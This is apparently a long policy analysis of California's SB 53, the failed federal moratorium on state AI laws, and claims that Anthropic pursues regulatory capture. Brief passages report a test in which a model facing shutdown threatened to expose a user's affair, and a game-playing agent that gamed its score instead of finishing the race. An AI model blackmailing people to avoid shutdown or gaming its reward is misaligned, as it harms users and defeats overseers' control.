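The votes don't suggest that Anthropic's endorsement was decisive. The Assembly passed SB 53 by 57 to 7 on 12 September and the Senate by 29 to 8 the next day, so it had votes to spare in both houses. Opposition had also shrunk since SB 1047. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations registered against that bill, while the committee listed nine against SB 53, although it warned that some groups' positions might not reflect the latest amendments. Legislators had removed most of what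 SB 1047's opponents feared, which explains the smaller opposition better than Anthropic's support does.

If the endorsement had an effect, it was probably on Newsom. He had to decide whether to sign a bill that most of the industry's lobbyists still disliked, and Anthropic, a developer based in San Francisco, was telling him that it could accept the rules. But he had commissioned the report behind the bill, and his office had helped negotiate the amendments, so by September he would have found a second veto hard to explain even without Anthropic's endorsement. He said that the bill "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

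### The first frameworks and Anthropic's abandoned pledge

Anthropic was the first major company to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. It describes capability tiers and the company's approach to safeguards, much as its Responsible Scaling Policy does.

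Anthropic kept the new framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework would be used to comply with SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy" and could go beyond the law or differ from it. In the same announcement, Anthropic argued that SB 53 ensured companies could not quietly abandon such commitments as their models grew more capable or competition intensified.

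Two months later, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. SB 53 seems to have required very little of the company when it did so. The law requires a company to publish and justify a change within 30 days only if the change is to the framework it adopts under the law, and Anthropic had made the pledge in its voluntary policy. If it also changed the compliance framework, it had to publish and justify that change. The ban on misleading statements would have stopped it from claiming that the pledge still held. Anthropic did not need anyone's permission to change either document, and the state could not have objected that the new policy was less safe.

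Keeping two documents can reasonably be defended, because a company will promise more in a voluntary policy if the attorney general cannot fine it for falling short, and the public may benefit from the more ambitious promises. But those promises remain as easy to withdraw as they were in 2023. Anthropic had told legislators that SB 53 would counter the pressure on developers to scale back their safety programmes, then withdrew its best-known safety promise within two months of the law taking effect. The law's supporters can point out that Anthropic did so openly, but the episode suggests that a disclosure law does little to hold developers to commitments that could block a release.

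### Enforcement and incidents in 2026

The same month, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, made the first public accusation of a breach. It alleged that OpenAI had violated the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). The dispute was about whether the model was autonomous enough for OpenAI's framework to require extra safeguards. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked that level of autonomy, since an earlier and less capable model had already topped benchmarks for working autonomously. The group added that if the framework's wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

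The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. A case like this would be awkward to bring because the attorney general would have to show that OpenAI had broken a rule it wrote itself, and a vaguely worded rule is harder to break. SB 53 therefore gives developers some reason to write vaguely. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called a violation "especially embarrassing" given that the law only requires developers to adopt a plan of their choice and be honest about it.

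The accusation also came from outside the government, as critics of the law had predicted. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had warned that the state would have no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The audits that legislators dropped would have provided regular checks, but only from 2030.

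OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of July 2026 exposed a more serious gap. It triggered none of SB 53's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico. Under the September amendments, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July 2025 text had also counted damage to property or financial rights, and might well have covered an attack on another company's systems. If so, the state did not receive a report on one of the following year's most important AI incidents because legislators had narrowed the definition to satisfy opponents.

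This narrowing is hard to attribute to Anthropic. In its 2024 letter, the company had asked for more time to report incidents, and in its endorsement it mentioned incident reporting only with approval, but it did not object to the change either. The New York bill pending at the same time took the approach California had abandoned and covered events that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt.

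On 21 August 2026, OpenAI, which had withheld its support for SB 53 in 2025, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development. These requests went beyond what Anthropic had obtained.

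Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 for one of its sponsors, found OpenAI's account of its earlier support for SB 53 "a little funny", according to The Next Web. He still welcomed the request, because policymakers were not used to the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release, and hearing it from OpenAI helped. His reaction supports part of the seat-at-the-table argument, that policymakers give a developer's word more weight than an advocate's. It also shows that the developer need not be safety-focused. A recent embarrassing incident may have moved OpenAI more than any long-standing commitment did.

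The request came in the last days of the legislative session, which left little time to act on it. Newsom did sign other AI bills that month or soon after, including legislation on independent audits, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Legislators had cut independent audits from SB 53 and returned to the subject within a year.

Much of the law's effect still depends on how officials apply it. In November 2026, Ziosi and twelve co-authors, several of whom had worked on the governor's report, wrote that California had yet to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort the information it receives about incidents. They defended SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later laws, but thought the state needed more information about serious incidents and a stronger system of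 outside assessment. The first official evidence is due in 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must start giving legislators an annual, anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

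## Federal attempts to block state AI laws, May to December 2025

While Scott Wiener waited for the governor's working group to finish its report, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. On 13 May 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill. The House passed the package on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, according to Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025). If the Senate had agreed, California could still have enacted SB 53, the bill Wiener was planning, but could not have enforced it until 2035.

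### What the moratorium would have blocked

The House text, reproduced in full in Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), barred states and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Automated decision systems included any computational process, even ordinary statistical modelling, whose score or recommendation materially influenced a human decision. The text exempted provisions that carried a criminal penalty, and laws meant mainly to ease the adoption of AI, as long as those laws placed no special burdens on it. Lawyers disagreed about how much of general consumer law the ban covered, and a later draft exempted laws that applied to AI only incidentally.

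Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, listed laws that the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing (Cantwell, 2025, *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*). They included Colorado's rules against discrimination by AI systems, California's disclosure rules for training data, limits on deepfakes in political advertising, and the right of consumers in 17 states to opt out of automated profiling. She thought Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects a person's voice from imitation, might also be affected. The campaign group Public Citizen put the total at more than 200.

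Almost none of these laws dealt with catastrophic risk. No state had a frontier safety law in force, and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were still bills. Frontier safety was therefore a small part of what the moratorium would have blocked, which helps explain who opposed it.

Congress has overridden state laws before without putting federal rules in their place. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, gives the example of the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" while reducing federal regulation of them. But states kept their laws on pilots' licences, airport zoning and damaged luggage. The AI moratorium would have overridden a whole field of state law, and Bullock found no precedent for doing that without federal rules in exchange.

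### From a nationwide ban to a funding condition

The Senate took up the budget package under reconciliation, which lets a bill pass with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. The Byrd Rule keeps provisions unrelated to the budget out of such bills, so Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal spending. His text of 5 June made it a condition of grants from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which pays for internet connections in poorly served areas. The bill added $500 million to the program's existing $42.5 billion.

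Many insiders expected the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd Rule, to reject this. She accepted it over the weekend of 21 June (Mintz, 2025) but reopened the question a few days later. Critics had read Cruz's drafts as imposing the ban even on states that refused the new grants, or at least as putting all their existing grants at risk (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). The 26 June text made clear that a state risked its share of the $42.5 billion only if it accepted some of the new $500 million.

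This revision would have made the moratorium much less useful against frontier AI laws. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* points out that Montana and New York were due similar amounts from the program, equal to 22% of Montana's state budget but 0.3% of New York's. New York could have turned down the new grants and enforced the RAISE Act. The states least able to refuse them were mostly rural ones that had no plans to regulate frontier models.

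On Sunday 29 June, Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the moratorium's loudest Republican critic. It cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. But the exemptions applied only to laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and campaign groups warned that companies would use this condition to challenge the laws Blackburn wanted to protect. She withdrew from the deal the next day and said the provision could allow "Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

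Blackburn then joined Cantwell and Susan Collins, a Republican from Maine, in sponsoring an amendment to remove the moratorium. According to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), the Senate approved it 99 to 1 at about 4:30 a.m. on 1 July. Even Cruz voted for removal, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against.

Far fewer senators opposed the idea than the margin suggests. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group that supported the moratorium, said Republican leaders had planned a unanimous vote to reunite the party after Blackburn's reversal. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* quotes him calling the result "a really close win for opponents". Alvarez, who opposed the moratorium, agrees that the vote did not show near-unanimous rejection of a ban. She attributes the defeat to bad drafting and the contortions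 the Byrd Rule required.

### What Anthropic did

By the end of May, Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress to vote against the moratorium, according to two people cited in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). White House officials complained about the lobbying at a meeting, where they also brought up the company's hiring of former Biden administration staff. Anthropic declined to comment, and Albergotti does not name the members Anthropic approached. The company spent $3.1 million on federal lobbying across all issues in 2025, according to *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (Axios, 2026).

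Dario Amodei made the case publicly in a *New York Times* article on 5 June. He began with a test in which an Anthropic model, told that it would be shut down, threatened to reveal an affair that it had discovered in a user's emails. He compared such tests to putting an aircraft in a wind tunnel, since the point is to find the defects before the public does. He then gave two reasons for opposing the moratorium:

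1. **Ten years was too long.** AI systems could change the world fundamentally within two years, he wrote, and "in 10 years, all bets are off" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).
2. **Congress had nothing to put in place of state law.** He called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" that would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop".

As an alternative, Amodei asked Congress and the White House for a national transparency standard. Developers of the most capable models would have to publish how they test for dangers, what they do to reduce them, and how they decide whether a model is safe to release. Until Congress acted, states could pass narrow disclosure rules, which the federal standard would then replace (CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*).

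Amodei accepted that Congress might one day override state AI laws, but wanted it to write a federal rule first. A light national standard in place of fifty state ones would also have been convenient for Anthropic, which already published its safety practices. But in June 2025 such a standard was only a hope, and in the meantime Anthropic was asking to remain subject to whatever the states passed.

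Anthropic, however, belonged to TechNet, a trade association that had asked the White House earlier in the year for a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models "until national standards are adopted". The request was narrower than the House text, but it would have blocked the kind of law Anthropic later endorsed in California. Anthropic did not mention preemption in its own submission. TechNet's other members included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, and belonging to a large trade group doesn't show agreement with all its positions. But companies often let associations make their less popular requests for them.

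Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) set out the details of the proposed standard on 7 July, six days after the Senate vote. SB 53 contains the standard's main duties. To limit the standard to the largest developers, Anthropic suggested cut-offs of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Each developer would also certify that it was following its published framework, which had to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms and models acting autonomously against their developers' intentions. The proposal did not include outside audits or a new liability rule. Anthropic offered it for federal, state or international use and did not say whether a federal version should override stricter state laws. In June 2026, Anthropic opposed preemption unless Congress passed a sufficiently strong federal law.

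### What the other developers and investors wanted

Early in 2025, the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan, and the large developers responded with requests to the federal government. The table compares the requests that Obsolete collected with what each company did once Congress was considering the moratorium.

| Company | Request to the White House | Position on the moratorium |
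|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preemption, with a "purely voluntary" national framework | Chief lobbyist publicly supported preemption; chief executive Sam Altman warned that a patchwork of state laws would be "a real mess" |
| Google | Preemption, with a national framework for frontier models centred on national security | Lobbied for it through a trade group |
| Meta | Preemption of state laws that conflict with the administration's policy | Lobbied for it through a trade group; funded a campaign group that bought advertisements |
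| Microsoft | No mention of preemption | Lobbied for it through a trade group; warned of "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security" |
| Andreessen Horowitz | A federal law overriding state restrictions on developing models | Co-founder Marc Andreessen promoted it on social media |
| Anthropic | No mention of preemption | Lobbied against it |

The trade group was INCOMPAS. Its chief executive, the former congressman Chip Pickering, lobbied for the ban on behalf of members that also included Amazon (PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*). Working through associations kept the companies' names off an unpopular request. An anonymous technology lobbyist told Obsolete that the provision had really come from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm less practised at lobbying than the large companies, and that the others all wanted it but were afraid of looking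 greedy. This account comes from a single source, but it fits Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025), which also found that companies largely left the public argument to trade groups.

Microsoft's change of position is the most surprising, because it had never formally opposed SB 1047 and was the only one of these developers outside TechNet. By June it was on the same side as Meta. Google's position was closer to Anthropic's than it appears in the table, because both said they wanted a national framework for frontier models. But Anthropic wanted state laws to remain enforceable until Congress wrote one, while Google's trade group was lobbying to suspend them immediately.

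### Why the moratorium failed

Every Democrat was likely to vote against the moratorium, so four Republican votes would be enough to remove it. By 26 June, Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky had reportedly signed a letter asking the majority leader to take it out. Rick Scott of Florida told Bloomberg that states should be able to keep innovating, and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin thought that ten years "might be a little long".

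Blackburn's concerns were mostly about Tennessee. Her state is home to the country music industry and had recently passed the ELVIS Act, and she also wanted protection for children online. Hawley distrusted large technology companies. Other Republicans objected to Congress taking power away from the states, and officials in their home states shared that objection. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*, 17 Republican governors, 40 attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states opposed the plan. One letter had signatures from 260 Republican and 259 Democratic state legislators.

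Conservative activists also weakened the White House's support. Mike Davis, appearing on Steve Bannon's show, told viewers to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty" for "Big Tech monopolists". He said he also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral (Associated Press' *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban on state AI laws*). Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, publicly backed the ban, but Trump himself never said anything specific about it (Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy*, 2025), so senators could vote against it without defying him.

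Cruz's solution to the Byrd Rule increased opposition to the moratorium. Campaign groups told states that they could lose broadband money they had already been promised, which gave rural Republicans a reason to object even if they had no interest in AI (Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025)).

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had first proposed a moratorium in 2024, told the Associated Press that the "differentiating factor" was many Republicans' hostility towards Big Tech. Thierer supported the moratorium, so he had no obvious reason to flatter the people who defeated it. Mowshowitz, a commentator whose main concern is catastrophic risk, also concluded that the decisive opposition came from Republicans and had essentially nothing to do with such risks, although he presumed that the risks mattered in the background.

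There is no direct evidence that Anthropic changed a vote. Axios does not list the company among the opponents, and the Associated Press mentions only "some tech companies". Albergotti predicted in May that the lobbying probably wouldn't make much difference because the bill already faced major obstacles.

The moratorium would probably have failed even without Anthropic's opposition. The best argument for the company's influence is that one or two conversations could have decided the result, if Chilson is right that it was actually close. Private lobbying rarely leaves a public trace. Amodei also gave senators an answer to the claim that AI companies could not operate under state laws. But Democrats did not need that answer, and a developer worth $60 billion was unlikely to persuade Republicans who were angry at technology companies. Anthropic's reputation in the White House as a home for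 Biden officials can't have helped either.

Anthropic's opposition still had some value, since the company disagreed with its industry on a matter the administration cared about and annoyed officials whose goodwill it could have used. But the opposition is better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to speak publicly than of its influence in Washington.

### Whether the choice was transparency or nothing

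Critics thought Amodei had misdescribed what the states were doing. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* quotes Chilson's objection that the leading state proposals went far beyond disclosure to include audits, algorithmic assessments and, in some cases, criminal penalties. He thought the real choice was between a federal standard limited to transparency and "intrusive state regimes". Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, another libertarian think tank, supported national transparency rules but thought fifty separate state versions could make models less legible.

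Chilson was right about the bills. Colorado had enacted a duty of reasonable care against discrimination, the RAISE Act relied on liability as well as safety testing, and in July a California committee would add outside audits to SB 53. Amodei asked states not to be "overly prescriptive or burdensome", but he could not make them comply. Defeating the moratorium protected strict state laws as much as mild ones, including many that had nothing to do with frontier models. A start-up selling recruitment software would have benefited from the moratorium, and Anthropic opposed it without offering such companies anything.

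But the moratorium before Congress contained no rules for developers, so Chilson was comparing state laws with a federal transparency standard that did not exist. Jay Obernolte, one of the moratorium's main supporters in the House, had said in February 2025 that "we can't preempt something with nothing". The House text also fit poorly with Chilson's complaint about criminal sanctions, because it let states keep enforcing criminal penalties while blocking a simple disclosure rule backed by a fine. Cruz removed the exemption for criminal penalties in the Senate.

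Chilson called his preferred federal standard a "floor", but he described a fairly low ceiling that would have stopped states from adding their own audit and liability rules. On this point he disagreed with Amodei less than it seemed, since Amodei also expected a federal transparency standard to displace state rules eventually. Anyone who wants audits or liability rules therefore has reason to be wary of both positions.

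Supporters of state regulation also dispute the size of the burden. In November, Bullock thought that no state AI law then in effect significantly burdened developers, and that most of the bills would never pass. He accepted that a bad early law can lock an industry into bad practices, which gives Congress some reason to act before the harm appears. The complaint that state laws conflict was weaker. When Obsolete asked Chilson for two state laws that required companies to do incompatible things, he pointed to 57 different definitions of AI. Reading 57 definitions costs money, particularly for a small company without lawyers, but a business can usually satisfy them all by following the strictest.

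### The defence bill

By August 2025, the industry was trying again, with OpenAI, Meta and Google pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating them after five states had passed significant AI laws (Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025)). In September, Cruz published a legislative framework that again included a moratorium. He also introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies ask the government to suspend federal rules that hindered them.

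On 17 November, reports emerged that House Republican leaders wanted to put preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as essential to pass. Trump endorsed the idea on social media the next day. A week later the sponsors still had not published a text, so it was hard to tell what they were offering in return for the states' powers.

Congress left preemption out of the defence bill. Bullock had thought the attempt was unlikely to succeed. Outside reconciliation, Republicans needed about seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster, and Democrats had little reason to support a hurried provision with no public text. These obstacles explain the outcome without any contribution from Anthropic.

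Since June, more politicians had come to reject overriding state laws without replacing them, and Bullock expected any serious new proposal to include federal rules. The policy writer Dean Ball, for example, proposed a mandatory federal transparency regime, slightly stricter than the existing state ones, in exchange for preemption. That is close to the bargain in Amodei's article, but Amodei deserves little credit for it. Obernolte had stated the principle four months before the article appeared, and in December 2024 a bipartisan House task force had discussed pairing preemption with a strong federal standard. Republicans also needed Democratic votes, which would have pushed them towards some such deal anyway.

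### The executive order and its task force

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order seeking a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. A president cannot repeal a state law. As Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*, the order instead created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, ordered a review to identify "onerous" ones, and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that had them. The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish the review and refer laws to the task force.

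The order named only one state law, Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). But the order could still be used against SB 53 and other laws on catastrophic risk, because "onerous" could describe almost any duty placed on a developer, and an administration that wanted minimal regulation would decide what it meant.

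SB 53 took effect on 1 January as planned. Anthropic had published its compliance plan eight days after the order, and repeated in it that the company had "long advocated for a federal framework" (Anthropic). The company still treated state law as binding until Congress replaced it, consistent with what Amodei had written in June.

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force on 9 January in a memorandum, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). Its "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with the administration's policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department missed its deadline for the review meant to identify laws to challenge, and still had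 not published it in about May.

On 9 April, the frontier developer xAI sued Colorado to stop its algorithmic discrimination law before it took effect on 30 June. The Justice Department joined the lawsuit later that month and argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). The department objected in particular to an exemption for algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. It did not tell Axios whether the case was part of the task force's work.

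By July, Colorado had repealed the law, though the administration was still citing it in a new proposal against state AI rules (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The lawsuit may have hastened the repeal, but Colorado's legislators probably already had doubts, since they had delayed the law's start from February to June before the department intervened.

In August the department also supported xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into nude images (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)). Neither the Colorado nor the Minnesota law required developers to test for catastrophic risk or publish a safety framework. Challenging a disclosure law like SB 53 would require a different argument from the equal-protection one used in Colorado, because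 such a law does not tell developers how to treat people of different races or sexes.

In November 2026, the Justice Department moved the task force that sues states over their AI laws into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which will also lead criminal prosecutions involving AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*). Bondi had made challenging state laws the original task force's only job, but it is now one of several duties of a larger body.

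## The regulatory capture accusation tested against the laws

In October 2025, while technology companies were looking for another way to override state AI laws, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025).

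### The exchange of October 2025

Sacks was answering a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had just published a speech about his fear of AI, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). In it, Clark compared the public to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds real creatures instead of a pile of clothes. He recalled an experiment from 2016, when he and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI. An AI playing a boat-racing video game learned to drive in circles and set its boat on fire, because that scored more points than finishing the race. Clark thought modern language models had the same basic problem, and he could see them starting to design their successors.

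The speech contained little policy. Clark wanted companies to listen more to labour groups and religious leaders, and he urged the public to force developers to publish data on jobs, mental health, child safety and misaligned AI. He did not ask for licences, a new agency or limits on open models. Sacks's best evidence in the speech is a passage where Clark said that he expected a crisis, that a crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", and that he wanted policy ideas ready for it. But campaigners of all kinds plan for crises, and the only measure he named was a transparency regime.

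Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Most of the people who joined the dispute had a stake in it. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Hoffman, whose venture capital firm had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". Elon Musk, who ran a competitor, sided with Sacks. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused safety groups of using their influence in California to make law for the whole country. His objection has some force because most of the largest developers are based there, but it applies to state regulation in general, whatever the quality of the law.

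Amodei replied on 21 October with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that SB 53 exempted any company with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had supported this exemption to protect start-ups and "proposed an early version of it". He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them used Anthropic's models.

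The argument about customers is weaker than it looks. Anthropic could depend on start-ups that build products on Claude and still profit from harming those that compete with it by training rival models or building on free ones.

His claim about the exemption is more useful because the dates support it. Anthropic's July 2025 proposal suggested a cut-off of about $100 million in revenue, and a California committee wrote the same figure into SB 53 that month. The evidence is only moderately good, since $100 million is a round number that the committee could have chosen independently, and the claim comes from Anthropic itself. If the claim is right, Anthropic's clearest influence on who must obey SB 53 was to exempt smaller companies.

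Sacks was wrong to call Anthropic "principally responsible" for state regulation. Advocacy groups sponsored both of Scott Wiener's bills, and Anthropic campaigned on catastrophic risk, while most state AI laws dealt with other matters.

### The case made by investors and open-weight developers

Later critics made a better argument than Sacks's by focusing on open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), written for Andreessen Horowitz, argues that these models are cheap and that developers are free to change them, so start-ups and researchers are likely to build on them. If that is right, a rule that discourages the release of open models would hurt thousands of small companies that never train a large model. Exempting developers with low revenue would not help those companies if they relied on a model from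 Meta, because Meta's revenue would be too high to qualify.

On 24 July 2026, a group of companies led by Microsoft published an open letter against restricting these models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and Y Combinator, with OpenAI joining later. The signatories argued that closed models are not inherently safe, because these can also fail or be misused in ways outsiders cannot detect. Many of them have commercial reasons for this view. Nvidia, for instance, sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model. But their argument does not depend on their motives, and it applies to Anthropic, whose models outsiders can test only on the company's terms.

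*Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, offers a helpful comparison with medicine. If the makers of patented drugs designed the approval process for generics and made it too expensive for generics to reach the market, the process would protect the incumbents even though it was about safety on paper. In AI, the generic drug would be an open model that does most of what Claude does at a much lower price.

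Anthropic has an obvious motive to want such a process. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) describes the leading models as basically commodities, and notes that open-source and Chinese competitors only a few months behind give away similar ones. The leading companies therefore have little time to recover the cost of each model, and almost any restriction on the free alternatives would give them more time.

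The investor Joe Lonsdale is an unusual critic because he owns part of Anthropic. According to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*, he warned in September 2026 that the safety rules Anthropic and OpenAI were promoting could create an oligopoly, but he also praised Anthropic's performance and said he was proud to back it. He would share in an oligopoly's profits, so his warning deserves more weight than a competitor's. But he also co-founded Palantir and invests in many other technology companies, so he may have more to lose from regulation than to gain from it.

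These critics all describe what might happen under future rules. Whether Anthropic has already raised a barrier depends on who must comply with the existing laws and how much compliance costs.

### Who pays under SB 53

A developer has duties under SB 53 only if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. The price of that much computing can be estimated in three steps:

1. Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. This is about 40% of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip.
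2. Dividing 10^26 by 4 × 10^14 gives 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of work for one chip, or about 69 million chip-hours.
3. At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, the training run costs about $140 million.

A start-up with 100 such chips would need 79 years to reach the threshold, while a company with 30,000 would need a little over three months.

The cost is proportional to the rent, which varies with the contract and the market. At $4 an hour the run would cost about $280 million, and at $1 an hour about $70 million. Newer chips do more work per hour but cost more to rent. None of these figures includes staff, data or failed experiments, so the full cost of developing such a model is higher. Within this range, the threshold excludes nearly every start-up, though it will exclude fewer as computing gets cheaper. If a chip-hour with the same output fell to 20 cents, the run would cost $14 million, and legislators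 would have to amend the law to raise the threshold.

SB 1047 would have adjusted to lower prices automatically, because its compute threshold applied only to training runs that also cost more than $100 million. Under the same assumptions, a run of 10^26 operations costs less than that once the rent drops below $1.44 an hour. SB 53 has no cost condition and instead protects small companies through the revenue threshold.

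SB 53 protects lower-revenue developers less completely than Amodei has claimed. He wrote in an August 2026 post on X that SB 53 and SB 1047 "completely exempt" companies below a certain revenue or training cost. But SB 53's lighter duties, such as reporting incidents and publishing a short report with each new model, apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

He also wrote that Anthropic had objected to SB 1047's lower threshold. Anthropic's July 2024 letter only weakly supports this, because the company's own plan applied to models costing more than $100 million, though it wanted an agency to have the power to raise that figure.

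Still, the lighter duties are hardly a barrier to entry. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists seven things the short report must contain: the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the types of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on using it. An employee could write most of this in an afternoon, a small expense for a company that can spend $140 million on computing.

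A developer with more than $500 million in revenue must also write and follow a safety framework. If this costs $5 million a year, an assumption generous to the critics, it would take 1% of revenue at a company just over the threshold. It would take less than 0.01% at Anthropic, which was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue by August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The burden is heavier for the smaller company, as Stigler's theory predicts, but 1% of revenue is unlikely to keep a serious competitor out of the market.

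The revenue threshold also has a gap that favours new entrants. A laboratory can train a powerful model with investors' money before it sells anything, and it would then have only the lighter duties, however capable the model. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars without a product on sale. A subsidiary of a large company can't use this gap, because the law counts the revenue of affiliates. Anthropic's July 2025 proposal included an alternative cut-off based on research or capital spending, which could have covered a well-funded laboratory with no sales, but the final law doesn't include it.

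Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, notes that start-ups dispute the idea that revenue exemptions spare them from compliance costs. Their objection is plausible because a growing company may have to prepare for the threshold years in advance, and larger suppliers may pass on their costs or add conditions to their contracts. But a supplier with billions in revenue that spends $5 million on compliance has little cost to pass on.

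SB 53 is also fairly lenient toward open models. The framework it requires must cover the security of "unreleased model weights", so publishing a model does not break the rule. The law also lacks the shutdown duty that had been open-source developers' main complaint about the early SB 1047.

The entry-barrier charge fits the EU's rules slightly better. Their computing threshold is ten times lower, or about $14 million under the same assumptions, and the duties above it are heavier. But legislators set that threshold in the AI Act before anyone drafted the code that Anthropic signed. Mistral, which is far smaller than Anthropic, was also one of the code's first supporters, which would be surprising if the code had been written to exclude small companies.

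Google and Meta could most easily afford to comply with California's SB 53, so they had the most to gain if the law kept competitors out, yet neither publicly supported it. The accusation that SB 53 is a barrier to entry fails on the evidence of the law's text, its compliance costs and the politics around it.

### Whether stricter tests for leading models help challengers

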